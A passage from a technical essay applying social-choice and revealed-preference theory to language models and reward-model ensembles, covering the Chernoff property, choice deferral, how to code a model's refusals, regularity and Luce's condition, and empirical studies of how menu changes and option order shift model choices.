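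An example from Nasipuri and colleagues shows how features limit the possible rankings, and it fits the nine reward models above if we treat them as annotators. Suppose the only feature is caution, which is 0 for the short reply, 1 for the full reply and 2 for the referral. A weighted score can then only rank the replies from most to least cautious, rank them in reverse, or tie them all. The majority order is the full reply, the referral and then the short reply, so no weighted score can produce it. If the weight on caution is 1, adding 1.001 to the full reply's score produces the majority order, because the full reply then scores 2.001, the referral 2 and the short reply 0.

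Nasipuri and colleagues calculate the smallest total correction of this kind that would satisfy the requirements. Such corrections apply only to replies in the training data, so they also propose a way to train the weights to violate fewer requirements. On a dataset of human deliberation, this method produced 16.12% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training with the same features.

A test of the Chernoff property would not detect any of these failures. A reward model that overrules a unanimous preference still gives each reply one score, so a system that follows it passes the test.

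When majority preferences form a cycle, a decisive rule must either overrule a majority on some pair or violate the Chernoff property, and better training cannot change this. Suppose one majority prefers the short reply to the full one, another prefers the full reply to the referral, and a third prefers the referral to the short reply. Whichever of the three the rule chooses, a majority prefers one of the others. If the rule follows that majority when offered only those two replies, it rejects a reply that it chose from the larger menu, which violates the property.

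A single reward model always does the former. Nash learning from human feedback, one of the methods in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, does the latter. It trains a language model towards a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average. If the three majorities are equally large, the ideal mix gives each reply a probability of one third. When the referral is removed from the menu, the ideal mix always gives the short answer, so the full answer's probability falls from one third to zero. Pairwise majority and majority endorsement keep the Chernoff property without overruling any of the three majorities, but they choose no reply when all three are on the menu.

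## Menus from which nothing is chosen

A menu can have no majority choice even when every reward model ranks a single reply first. If an ensemble has two reward models and they rank the short and full replies in opposite orders, each reply gets one vote and neither has a majority. The earlier ensemble of nine also had no majority choice, because no reply came first in more than four rankings of the whole menu.

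Most choice theory excludes menus from which nothing is chosen by assuming decisiveness, meaning that something is chosen from every menu. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) points out that theorists usually make this assumption part of the definition of a choice rule, although it restricts behaviour. The assumption is natural in a theory of single rankings, because a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a top option. Most experiments also require subjects to choose something, so the data contain no refusals to explain.

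### Three reasons to decline a menu

Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, compares two people shopping for insurance. One already has a policy and keeps it, which is a choice of one option over the others. The other has no insurance and leaves without any, which is a choice of nothing. Gerasimou gives three reasons for choosing nothing, with a model of each:

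- The options may be unacceptable. The person has a complete ranking with a threshold, and chooses the best option only if it is above the threshold.
- The options may be hard to compare. The person's ranking leaves some pairs uncompared, and they choose an option only if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu.
- The menu may be too complex. The person has a complete ranking and chooses the best option, but only if the menu's complexity is within some limit, such as a maximum number of options.

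All three models have the Chernoff property. When a menu shrinks, an option above the threshold stays above it, an option at least as good as all the others stays at least as good as those that remain, and the menu does not become more complex. The models differ in which menus a person declines.

| Reason for declining | Accepts any option offered alone? | After declining a menu, declines every smaller one? | After declining a menu, declines every larger one? |
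|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable options | no | yes | not always |
| Options hard to compare | yes | no | not always |
| Menu too complex | yes | no | yes |

A single voter can represent either of the first two models. An unacceptable option rules itself out, and two options that the person cannot compare rule each other out. The third model needs more than one voter because it violates the expansion condition. Suppose a system prefers the full reply to the short one and the short one to the referral, but declines any menu of more than two replies. It chooses the full reply from both pairs that contain it, but chooses nothing from the whole menu.

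In an earlier section, a majority vote among three strict rankings produced exactly these choices. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell whether they came from an overloaded system with one ranking or from a divided ensemble.

### Encyclopedias, CD players and headsets

The best-known human example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children. According to Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, Schelling found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and bought neither, but would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there. In symbols:

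c({first}) = {first}, c({second}) = {second}, c({first, second}) = ∅.

These choices have the Chernoff property. The property restricts choices from a smaller menu only when the rule chose something from a larger one, and Schelling chose nothing from the pair.

The reverse pattern violates the property. Suppose a customer buys the first encyclopedia when the shop has three, but buys nothing when it has only the first and second. Gerasimou considers this irrational, because buying the first of three suggests that it is at least as good as the other two, and the smaller menu still includes it.

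The weak axiom of revealed preference can hold despite this violation. In the version Gerasimou uses, if someone chooses x from a menu and rejects y, they must never choose y when x is available. Our customer never chooses the second encyclopedia, so the axiom holds. This version implies the Chernoff property for decisive rules, but for other rules we have to test the property separately.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested Schelling's pattern in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). In the experiments, as Shafir and colleagues describe them, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop offered only a cheap Sony, 66% of 121 students said they would buy it and 34% would wait. A second group of 124 could also buy a better and more expensive Aiwa. In that group, 27% chose each player and 46% would wait. In a third group of 62, the second player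 was an inferior Aiwa that cost more than the Sony, and only 24% would wait. So the share who would wait rose only when the second player made the decision harder.

In another experiment, which used real goods, 75% of students who could exchange $1.50 for a metal pen did so. When a pair of plastic pens was also available, only 47% exchanged the money for either option.

These experiments offered each menu to different people, so they do not show what any one person chose from both. If the first two groups of students were alike, though, at least 12% of them would buy the Sony when it was the only player on sale but wait when both players were on sale. Alcantud and colleagues write in the journal version of their paper that these experiments contradicted Schelling's pattern. In their preprint, they write that the experiments demonstrated it, which agrees with the results.

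*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments at the University of St Andrews in which each participant saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". One in four participants could win a headset from a randomly selected menu. A winner who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second, and then had to choose.

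The analysis covers 128 people who had to choose and 154 who could defer. About a third of the second group deferred at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of the menus. If we ignore the deferrals, 71% of the second group satisfied the weak axiom, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. But if we count deferrals as departures from a complete ranking, only 44% of the second group behaved as if they had one, and the group looks less consistent than those who had to choose.

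Part of the gap between 71% and 57% arises because people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who choose at random from the same menus. About 10% of these simulated people passed in the group that could defer, and almost none passed in the group that could not. Subtracting those rates leaves 61% for the group that could defer and 57% for the other.

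Difficulty comparing the headsets explains the deferrals better than the other two reasons do. Gerasimou's model of incomplete rankings fitted better than a complete ranking for 81% of the people who deferred, although it fitted only 30% of them perfectly. One person chose headset v from {v, w, y} and z from {z, w, y}, but chose nothing from {v, z} or from all four. People did not defer noticeably more often when menus were larger, so there was no sign of overload with up to five headsets. The experiments are a weaker test of whether people deferred because the options were unacceptable, because the researchers excluded 58 people who deferred when offered a single headset, reasoning that they could only lose money by waiting.

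Dohmen and Gerasimou tested the Chernoff property directly. They counted it as a violation if someone chose a lottery from one menu and then deferred on a smaller menu that contained it. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries five times each. In the first round, 62% violated the property at least once. By the fifth round the share had fallen to 33%, although the participants received no feedback.

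Deferral cannot account for most of these violations. Only 50 people deferred in the first round, while 190 violated the property, so at least 140 violated it without deferring. Some of them may have been indifferent between options, which can look like a violation because the experiment recorded only one choice from each menu each time.

People again deferred more often when the comparison was hard. They deferred in 192 of 1,540 decisions between two lotteries with awkward probabilities and no clear winner, but in only 32 of 3,080 decisions on the two menus where one of the two lotteries was clearly better.

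### Two pairs of rivals

An ensemble of just two rankings can produce Schelling's choices by majority if each ranks a different encyclopedia first. But with two such pairs of options, there may be no ensemble that can produce the choices by majority.

Suppose a user asks a language model about a sore knee, and there are four possible replies: rest, exercise, heat and ice. Rest and exercise are rivals, and so are heat and ice. The model accepts a reply unless its rival is also on the menu:

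| Menu | Chosen |
|---|---|
| rest | rest |
| rest, heat | rest, heat |
| rest, exercise | nothing |
| rest, heat, ice | rest |
| all four | nothing |

The other menus follow the same pattern. This rule has the Chernoff property. If it chooses rest from a menu, exercise is not on that menu and so cannot be on any smaller menu drawn from it. A single voter explains every choice, because we can let rest and exercise rule each other out, and likewise heat and ice.

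No ensemble of rankings can produce this rule by majority, even if we allow ties. Suppose K rankings did. On the menu of rest and exercise, every ranking endorses at least one of the two, so the two options get at least K votes in total. Neither has a majority, so neither has more than K/2. Each must therefore have exactly K/2, and no ranking can tie them, because a tie would bring the total above K. The same argument applies to heat and ice.

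Now consider the four menus that contain one reply and the opposite pair. The rule chooses the single reply each time:

- rest from {rest, heat, ice};
- exercise from {exercise, heat, ice};
- heat from {heat, rest, exercise};
- ice from {ice, rest, exercise}.

Each ranking can support at most two of these four choices. We only need to check rankings that put rest above exercise and heat above ice, since the other cases differ only in the names.

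- If rest is above heat, it is also above ice, so the ranking rejects the choices of heat and ice.
- If heat is above rest, it is also above exercise, so the ranking rejects the choices of rest and exercise.
- If rest and heat tie, the ranking endorses both of them, but exercise is below heat and ice is below rest, so it rejects the other two.

The four choices therefore have at most 2K votes in total. But each needs more than K/2 votes, which adds up to more than 2K, so no such ensemble exists.

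Changing the required share does not help. At share s, neither rival may have more than sK votes on its own pair. Each ranking gives the pair one vote, or two if it ties them, so at most (2s − 1)K rankings can tie a given pair. A ranking that ties one of the two pairs can endorse at most three of the four choices, and one that ties both can endorse all four. The total is then at most 2K + 2(2s − 1)K = 4sK, while the four choices need more than 4sK. (If s is below one half, the rankings cannot even leave both rivals unchosen on their own pair.)

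The rule also does not fit Gerasimou's model of options that are hard to compare. It accepts both replies when the choice is between rest and heat, and both when the choice is between heat and exercise. In that model, rest would then be as good as heat and heat as good as exercise, so rest would be as good as exercise. The rule would therefore have to accept both rest and exercise when they are the only replies available, but it does not.

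### Rankings with a cut-off

We can solve this problem by letting voters reject options outright. A *cut-off* is a level in a ranking below which the voter never endorses an option, even when it is the only one on the menu. A ranking with a cut-off endorses

v(A) = {x ∈ A : x is above the cut-off and nothing in A ranks above x}.

This is Gerasimou's model of unacceptable options. A reward model with a minimum acceptable score works this way. It is also a voter in the sense of Alcantud and colleagues' theorem, with every option below the cut-off ruling itself out.

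Five rankings with cut-offs can produce the rival-pairs rule by majority:

| Voter | Replies above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| First | rest, then exercise |
| Second | exercise, then rest |
| Third | heat, then ice |
| Fourth | ice, then heat |
| Fifth | all four, tied |

When exercise is absent, rest has a majority, with votes from the first, second and fifth voters. When exercise is present, the second voter switches to it, and rest has only two votes. Heat and ice make no difference, because the first two voters rank them below the cut-off and the fifth endorses everything. The same count applies to the other three replies. Each of the first four voters is like a reward model that accepts only one kind of advice.

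A choice rule, decisive or not, has the Chernoff property if and only if some ensemble of rankings, with ties and cut-offs allowed, endorses its choices by majority. The usual argument shows that majority endorsement implies the Chernoff property, because removing other options cannot push an option below a cut-off.

For the other direction, we can adapt the construction for decisive rules. For each option x that the rule ever chooses, list the largest menus from which it chooses x. For each menu B on the list, make a ranking as follows:

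- all the options outside B tie for first place;
- x comes next;
- the cut-off comes immediately below x, and the rest of B is below it.

The rest of B is below the cut-off, so we do not have to order it by successive choice, which was the step that required decisiveness.

If a menu has options outside B, this ranking endorses exactly those options. If the menu lies inside B, the ranking endorses x if the menu contains x, and nothing otherwise. By the Chernoff property, the rule also chooses x from every menu inside B that contains x.

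As in the earlier construction, an option therefore gets a free vote from each ranking whose menu B leaves it out, and additional votes on exactly the menus from which the rule chooses it. We equalise the free votes by adding rankings that put only one option above the cut-off. We then bring each option's free votes to exactly half the total by adding neutral voters if they are below half, or rankings with every option below the cut-off if they are above half. Only chosen options then have a majority. If the rule never chooses anything, one ranking that rejects every option is enough.

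For the rival-pairs rule, this construction gives the five voters in the table and one more neutral voter. The largest menu from which the rule chooses rest is {rest, heat, ice}, so the second voter ranks exercise first, rest second, and heat and ice below the cut-off. The other three replies give the first, third and fourth voters. Each reply has one free vote out of four, so the construction adds two neutral voters, although one would be enough.

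We can reach any other positive share by adding different numbers of neutral voters and of rankings that reject everything. Share 0 is still an exception, because it would require the choices to be path independent. The rival-pairs rule is not path independent, because removing the unchosen exercise reply makes rest acceptable.

Reward models do not automatically come with a minimum acceptable score. Adding 10 to every reply's score in a Bradley–Terry model fits the training comparisons equally well, so the comparisons cannot determine that minimum. Developers can set one themselves, or have the reward model also score a refusal and accept only replies that score higher than the refusal.

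### Coding a refusal by an AI system

Language models sometimes refuse to choose any of the replies on a menu. A tester can record a refusal in three ways:

- as an empty choice, c(A) = ∅;
- as the choice of an extra option, "decline", which is on every menu;
- as missing data, by leaving the menu out of the test.

The verdict can depend on which one the tester uses. Suppose one system's possible replies to the question about a cough are short, full and overdose, where overdose recommends a dangerous amount of cough medicine. This system refuses to choose from any menu that contains overdose. From other menus, it chooses short if it can, and full if not. Suppose a second system's possible replies are short, full and referral. It refuses to choose from {short, full}, but chooses full from every other menu that contains it, including {short, full, referral}. From menus without full, it chooses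 short if it can, and referral if not.

| System | Empty choice | "Decline" as an option | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | pass | violation | pass |
| Second | violation | violation | pass |

The first system passes if we code its refusals as empty choices, because it never chooses anything from a menu with the overdose reply. If we instead code "decline" as an option, the system chooses it from {short, full, overdose, decline} but not from {short, full, decline}, which violates the property. The second system fails under both codings because it chose full from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. If we leave out the menu it refused, we find no violation.

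If "decline" is treated as an option, the Chernoff property also requires that a system that declines a menu be willing to decline every smaller menu drawn from it. That makes sense if all the replies are unacceptable, but not if they are hard to compare or there are too many of them. Schelling would fail the test, because he would decline the pair of encyclopedias but accept either one alone. Gerasimou makes a similar point about the weak axiom, and prefers to record declining as an empty choice because the extra option hides how consistent people are when they do choose.

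The same effect appears in the group data on CD players. If waiting counts as an option, its share rose from 34% to 46% when the better Aiwa joined the menu. This violates *regularity*, the requirement that adding options never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. If waiting counts as choosing nothing, only the Sony's share matters, and it fell from 66% to 27%, which regularity allows.

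The codings also imply different ensembles. If "decline" is an option, the rule always chooses something, so the result for decisive rules applies. A system then passes exactly when a majority of some ensemble of rankings without cut-offs could have endorsed all its choices, including its refusals. (Menus without "decline" never occur, and we can fill in their choices by accepting every reply wherever the system was willing to decline.) If a refusal is coded as an empty choice, it needs no majority behind it and happens whenever no reply has majority support.

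This can make a pass misleading. Two reward models can produce the first system's choices by majority:

- one ranks short above full and puts overdose below its cut-off;
- the other ranks overdose above short above full, all above its cut-off.

With two rankings, a majority requires both. They agree on short or full when the overdose reply is absent and disagree whenever it is present, so the system refuses whenever it is present. Every ensemble of rankings with cut-offs that explains this system must include at least one that ranks overdose above short. This is because short has a majority when it is alone and loses it when overdose is added to the menu, and a ranking stops voting for short only if the added reply ranks higher. But the system may simply treat a dangerous reply on the menu as a sign that the request is unsafe, in which case its choices need not reflect any preference for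 the overdose.

The right coding depends on where the refusals come from. If a language model writes its own refusals, and its developers' reward models scored refusals during training, a refusal is a reply like any other, and "decline" should be an option. If the system refuses because its reward models failed to agree on a reply, the choice should be coded as empty. Missing data is appropriate for faults unrelated to the replies, such as a lost connection. Using it for real refusals makes the test easier to pass, and a system that refused every menu could never fail. When the source of the refusals is unknown, testers can report results with refusals coded as "decline" and again with them coded as empty choices.

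## Testing a language model's choices

After deciding how to record refusals, the tester must decide which menus to offer. In the simplest set-up, the tester gives a language model a question and a menu of candidate replies, asks it to pick one, and then asks again with a different menu. The picks can violate the Chernoff property only if one menu contains the other, because the property relates choices from a menu to choices from the smaller menus inside it.

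Choices from pairs cannot violate the property if the model accepts any reply offered alone. The only smaller menus within a pair are single replies, so a violation would require the model to pick, say, the short reply over the full one and then refuse the short reply when it is the only option. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) point this out in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* and add that nearly all experiments in which the same person chooses repeatedly offer only pairs. Developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons too, so neither those experiments nor this training data can test the property.

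### Which menus to offer

If the tester offers every menu, it is enough to check what happens when one option is removed at a time. Suppose a model picks x from a large menu but not from a smaller menu, contained in the large one, that still includes x. If we remove the options missing from the smaller menu one by one, the model must stop picking x at some step, and that step violates the Chernoff property.

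With five options and one pick per menu, this takes 26 menus and 39 checks:

| Options on the menu | Menus | Unpicked options to remove | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | none | 0 |

In each check, we remove one unpicked option and see whether the pick stays the same. If the model may also refuse single replies, there are five more menus and ten more checks.

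A model that picked at random would fail 23 of the 39 checks on average and would almost never pass them all. Of the about 310 billion ways to pick one option from each of the 26 menus, only 120 have the Chernoff property, one for each strict ranking of the five options.

Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more. A shorter test starts from the full menu and removes unpicked options one at a time, in random order, until two remain. The Chernoff property requires the model to pick the same option from every menu in this sequence. With ten options the test takes nine menus, and a model that picked at random would have a 1 in 362,880 chance of passing. But the test follows only one option, so it would miss a model that always picks its favourite and chooses inconsistently when the favourite is absent.

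A tester who leaves out menus can also miss a conflict. Suppose a model picks the short reply over the full one, the full reply over the referral, and the referral over the short reply. If the tester never offers all three together, no check fails. But as with the earlier cycle of majorities, no decisive rule with the Chernoff property agrees with these picks, although a rule that chooses nothing when offered all three can have the property and agree with them.

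We can quickly find such conflicts even when some menus are missing. We first look for an option that the model picked from every observed menu containing it. We set that option aside, ignore the menus that contained it, and repeat with the remaining options. If we can set every option aside, the order in which we did so is a strict ranking that explains all the picks. If we get stuck, the model has rejected each remaining option from some menu made up only of remaining options. A decisive rule would have to choose one of them from the whole remaining set, and would then violate the property. In the cyclic example, we get stuck at once because each reply loses to another.

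### When the answers vary

Language models usually produce replies by random sampling, so a model can pick different replies from the same menu. Recording only the most frequent pick can make an indifferent model look inconsistent. If a model is equally likely to pick each available reply, chance decides which one is most frequent in a sample. With three replies, the four recorded picks (one from each pair and one from all three) would then violate the Chernoff property about three times out of four.

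Even with unlimited answers, the verdict depends on how we turn frequencies into choices. Take the ensemble of nine reward models from the section on ways of combining them, in which short had four first places, full three and referral two. Suppose a system answers each request by drawing one of the nine at random and giving its favourite reply. The replies then have these shares:

| Menu | Short | Full | Referral |
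|---|---|---|---|
| short, full, referral | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| short, full | 44% | 56% | |
| full, referral | | 78% | 22% |
| short, referral | 44% | | 56% |

Ok and Tserenjigmid use a method that Peter Fishburn proposed in 1978. An option counts as chosen if its share is at least some fraction of the largest share on the menu. A fraction of 1 keeps only the most frequent answer, and a tiny fraction keeps everything the system ever picks. In our example, the verdict changes back and forth as we raise the fraction:

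| Fraction | Whole menu | Short, full | Full, referral | Short, referral | Chernoff property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | all three | both | both | both | holds |
| 0.4 | all three | both | full | both | fails |
| 0.6 | short, full | both | full | both | holds |
| 0.9 | short | full | full | referral | fails |

Ok and Tserenjigmid give a similar example for a broader notion of rationality and work out all the fractions at which the choices fail. Here the Chernoff property fails at fractions above 2/7 and up to 1/2, and again above 4/5.

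They count such failures as irrational even when each answer comes from a coherent ranking. Their example is a politician who acts as a committed republican or a committed socialist depending on a coin toss. Calling that politician irrational may be fair, but counting these failures as irrational makes the method unsuitable for detecting ensembles, since an ensemble of nine ordinary reward models produced them.

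The alternative is to test regularity, under which no option's share may rise when others are added to the menu. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), which applies choice models to retail, notes that researchers commonly view regularity as the weakest form of rational choice. It always holds if each answer is the menu's top option in a randomly drawn strict ranking and the chance of drawing each ranking does not depend on the menu. An option that a ranking puts first stays first when other options are removed, so its share cannot fall. In the example, full's share rises from 33% to 56% when the referral is removed, and no remaining option's share falls when any menu shrinks.

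Suppose we count a reply as chosen when its share reaches a fixed percentage, whatever the other shares are. Regularity holds exactly when these choices have the Chernoff property at every percentage. If shares never rise as menus grow, a reply that reaches the percentage on a large menu still reaches it when other replies are removed. If some reply's share does rise, setting the percentage at the higher share produces a violation, because the reply is chosen from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

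If we require a share of more than one half, and the system draws each ranking in an ensemble equally often, the chosen replies are exactly those with majority support in the ensemble.

Fishburn's method can also miss violations of regularity. Suppose the model gives the short answer 60% of the time and the full answer 40% when only those two are available, and adding the referral changes the shares to 65% short, 30% full and 5% referral. The short answer's share has risen, which violates regularity. But it was already the most frequent answer, and the full answer has fallen further behind it, so comparing the two menus reveals no violation at any fraction.

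With four or more options, regularity can hold even when no ensemble could have produced the answers by random draws. Suppose the short reply gets 50% against the full reply, 45% after we add either the referral or a fourth reply, and 30% after we add both. Each addition lowers the share, as regularity allows. But if each answer were the highest-ranked available reply in a randomly drawn ranking, each new reply would displace the short one in only 5% of draws. Both together could displace it in at most 10%, so its share would be at least 40%, not 30%.

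A tester can check all such requirements at once by measuring the distance from the observed frequencies to the nearest ones that a mixture of choosers could produce. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, develops a test for pairwise choices that estimates whether sampling error could explain this distance. The test needs a special method because the usual bootstrap, which resamples the data, can fail when the true frequencies lie on the boundary of what a mixture can produce.

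### How many answers, and in what order

Suppose a reply's true share is 60% on a menu and 50% after we remove another option, which violates regularity. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs about 390 answers per menu. The usual approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385,

and a version that pools the two shares gives 388. For all 26 menus of five options, that makes about 10,000 answers. Detecting a change from 55% to 50% would take roughly four times as many. Regularity forbids changes in only one direction, so a one-sided test would also be reasonable, and would need about 305 answers per menu for the ten-point change. Testers do not need repeated samples if they can read a model's probabilities directly, as they can with open-weight models.

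Testing regularity on every menu of five options involves 140 comparisons, because we have to follow every option on a menu, not only the most frequent one. At the 5% level, they could produce up to seven false alarms on average. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/140, the next with 0.05/139 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The method remains valid when comparisons share menus, as they do here. A tester would need about 960 answers per menu to detect the ten-point change at the strictest of these levels. Choosing a few comparisons in advance requires far fewer answers.

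The order of the options also affects the result. A model that always picks the first reply passes if the tester keeps the replies in a fixed order, because that order acts as a ranking, but it can fail if the order differs between menus. A model that always picks the second reply can fail even when the order is fixed. It would choose full from the list short, full, referral, then choose referral when short is removed, even though full is still available, which violates the Chernoff property.

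Shuffling the list for every request, or using every order equally often, prevents position alone from causing a violation. A model whose picks depend only on position then picks each of k replies 1/k of the time. This share falls as menus grow, so regularity holds. Such a model still passes, even though it ignores the content of the replies.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) measured how much the order of the options matters for 20 models. Two were versions of Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Twelve were reproductions of Jev, and six were generative language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered each of 1,700 exam questions eight times with the options in their original order and eight times with the order varied.

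Jev's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points from one order to another, but many of its individual answers changed. The share of questions on which it switched answers was about 26 percentage points higher when the order varied than when the questions were repeated in the same order. For the generative models, the difference was between 2 and 7 points. When the order varied, Jev gave a wrong answer at least once on 27–28% of the questions it had initially answered correctly, compared with about 9% when the order stayed the same. One reproduction gave identical answers in all eight repetitions but still lost 23% of its correct answers when the order varied. Repeating a question in one order is therefore a poor test of how much a model's choice depends on position.

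Song and colleagues also compared menus of different sizes. In a set of legal questions, Jev switched answers on 21–22% of those with four options and on 68–74% of those with 32. But each menu size had its own questions, and the researchers never removed an option from a question. No menu in their data is a subset of another, so the data cannot be used to test the Chernoff property or regularity. They do show that a researcher who tests only one order per menu could mistake order effects for violations of these properties.

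### Luce's condition

Most experiments that change a language model's menu test Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is stronger than regularity. *Luce's condition* requires the odds between two options to stay constant as the menu changes. If a system picks short twice as often as full when only those two are available, it must still do so when the referral is also available.

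Luce's condition implies regularity. If the odds between the remaining options stay constant, removing an option divides its share among them in proportion to their existing shares, so none of those shares can fall.

The standard counterexample to the converse involves a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. A second bus company starts running identical blue buses on the same route. To keep the odds between car and red bus even, and those between the two buses even, each of the three options would need a share of one third. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the bus trips between the two colours:

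| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | |
| After, under Luce's condition | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, more plausibly | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the more plausible case, the odds between car and red bus change from 1:1 to 2:1, which breaks Luce's condition. Regularity holds because neither the car's share nor the red bus's share rises. An ensemble could produce these choices if half of its rankings put the car first, a quarter put the red bus first and the blue bus second, and a quarter put the blue bus first and the red bus second.

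Unlike the Chernoff property, Luce's condition can fail in pairwise data. In an experiment on snacks that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Under Luce's condition, they should then have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks about 88% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. Si shows that a population of four groups would produce all three figures exactly, even if everyone followed a fixed ranking:

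- 58% rank KitKat above M&M's above fruit snacks;
- 23% rank fruit snacks above KitKat above M&M's;
- 16% rank fruit snacks above M&M's above KitKat;
- 3% rank KitKat above fruit snacks above M&M's.

A failure of Luce's condition is therefore no evidence against an ensemble of rankings.

### Adding options to a fixed pair

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the largest experiment on changing menus, a pre-registered test of Jev version 1.13.0. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, test questions and analysis code before taking any measurements, then made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev classified messages by what the customer or user wanted, and news stories by topic.

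For each text, the researchers measured the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong label. They then added a third label, which could be unrelated to the text's domain, random, similar to the correct label, similar to the wrong one, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. They used all six orders of the three labels. They analyzed the odds on 647 texts where both original labels had a probability of at least 5%.

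Jev does not give exactly the same probabilities each time, so some changes in the odds are noise. The researchers measured each set of labels twice, used the difference between the two measurements to estimate the noise, and subtracted it. In the two main datasets, the remaining changes were between 0.20 and 0.52 in log-odds, or roughly 22% to 68% in the odds. The noise was 0.15 to 0.17 in log-odds. All ten main tests, one for each kind of added label in each dataset, remained significant after Holm's correction.

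Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label repeats the story of the two buses. On average, the probabilities changed as follows:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| After | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Under Luce's condition, the correct label's probability should fall to about 49%, but it kept nearly all its probability. Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it reworded. These averages therefore violate Luce's condition, but they satisfy regularity because both original labels lost probability.

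The results for unrelated labels are stronger evidence against regularity. On average these labels received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet adding one changed the log-odds between the other two options by 0.20 to 0.23. When the new label receives almost no probability, a change in the odds between the other two must raise the probability of one of them. Starting from even odds, a change of 0.2 raises it from 50% to 55%. The researchers left a test of regularity to future work, but this result strongly suggests that Jev violates it on some texts.

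Their data also provide evidence about the Chernoff property. On the banking dataset, adding an unrelated label changed the most probable label for 5.6% of texts. The unrelated label had so little probability that nearly all these changes must have been switches between the original two labels. Such switches violate the property if we count the most probable label as the model's choice. Repeating an identical call changed the most probable label 1.0% of the time, but this is a slightly unfair baseline because the 5.6% counts a change in either of two orders, so a random change had two chances to occur. Adding a paraphrase changed the most probable label for 14.7% of texts, but in many of those cases the paraphrase itself may have become the most probable label, which the property allows.

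Longer lists had larger effects. Increasing the number of labels from two to 255 changed the log-odds by about 1 when the extra labels came from other domains, enough to move a probability of 70% to roughly 46% or 86%.

The researchers also had Jev answer a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding other labels then hardly changed the ratio between the answers, as we would expect when each option has its own score. But picking the label with the highest score was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list. Seeing the alternatives together apparently helps Jev choose correctly and makes its probabilities depend on the menu.

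*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested Luce's condition on 21 open models that use the same interface as Jev. Each test added an off-topic option to a menu, removed an option, or offered only two of the options. A model passed if the probabilities of the options in both menus, rescaled to add up to 100%, changed by at most five percentage points. On average, the models passed 75.5% of the tests. Three passed all of them, and the worst passed a third.

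A model that ignored the question and gave every option the same probability would also pass all of these tests. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark would be 39.8%, compared with more than 80% for most of the models Feng tested. Testers therefore need to report accuracy alongside consistency.

Passing Feng's removal test also limits how badly a model can violate regularity. Rescaling can only raise the shares of the remaining options, so if the model's new probabilities are within five points of the rescaled ones, none can have fallen by more than five points. A failure is harder to interpret, because a share may have fallen or the shares may only have risen unevenly. The benchmark's menus are nested, so its data could be used to test regularity and the Chernoff property directly, but Feng reports scores only for Luce's condition.

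### Choosing between investments

Classification tasks have correct answers, so they reveal little about preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The models chose between investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk. A typical menu offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The researchers also presented each menu with the investments swapped to cancel out position effects.

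The researchers tested six conditions, and the models did almost perfectly on several. All twelve reliably preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1. The models did worst overall on Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. To test it, the researchers added a third investment with a lower return and higher risk than the other two, and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). For a single comparison, the lowest score corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and the highest to a change of about 17%.

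A tiny change in behaviour can produce a low score. If a model's probability of picking one investment rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the odds become ten times as large, although the model picks it almost every time in both cases. Gemma 4 responded most strongly to differences between investments and Llama 3.1 (8B) least, so part of the gap in their scores may come from how extreme their odds were to begin with.

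Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength does not, and that the instability shows only when a model is nearly indifferent. This is weak support for the Chernoff property, because a change in strength alone does not change which investment the model is most likely to pick. Their data on menus of two and three investments could test this directly, but they report how much the odds changed, not how often the more likely pick switched. The same data could also test regularity. If a model hardly ever picks the inferior third investment, any change in the odds must raise the share of one of the other two, which would violate regularity.

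### Decoys

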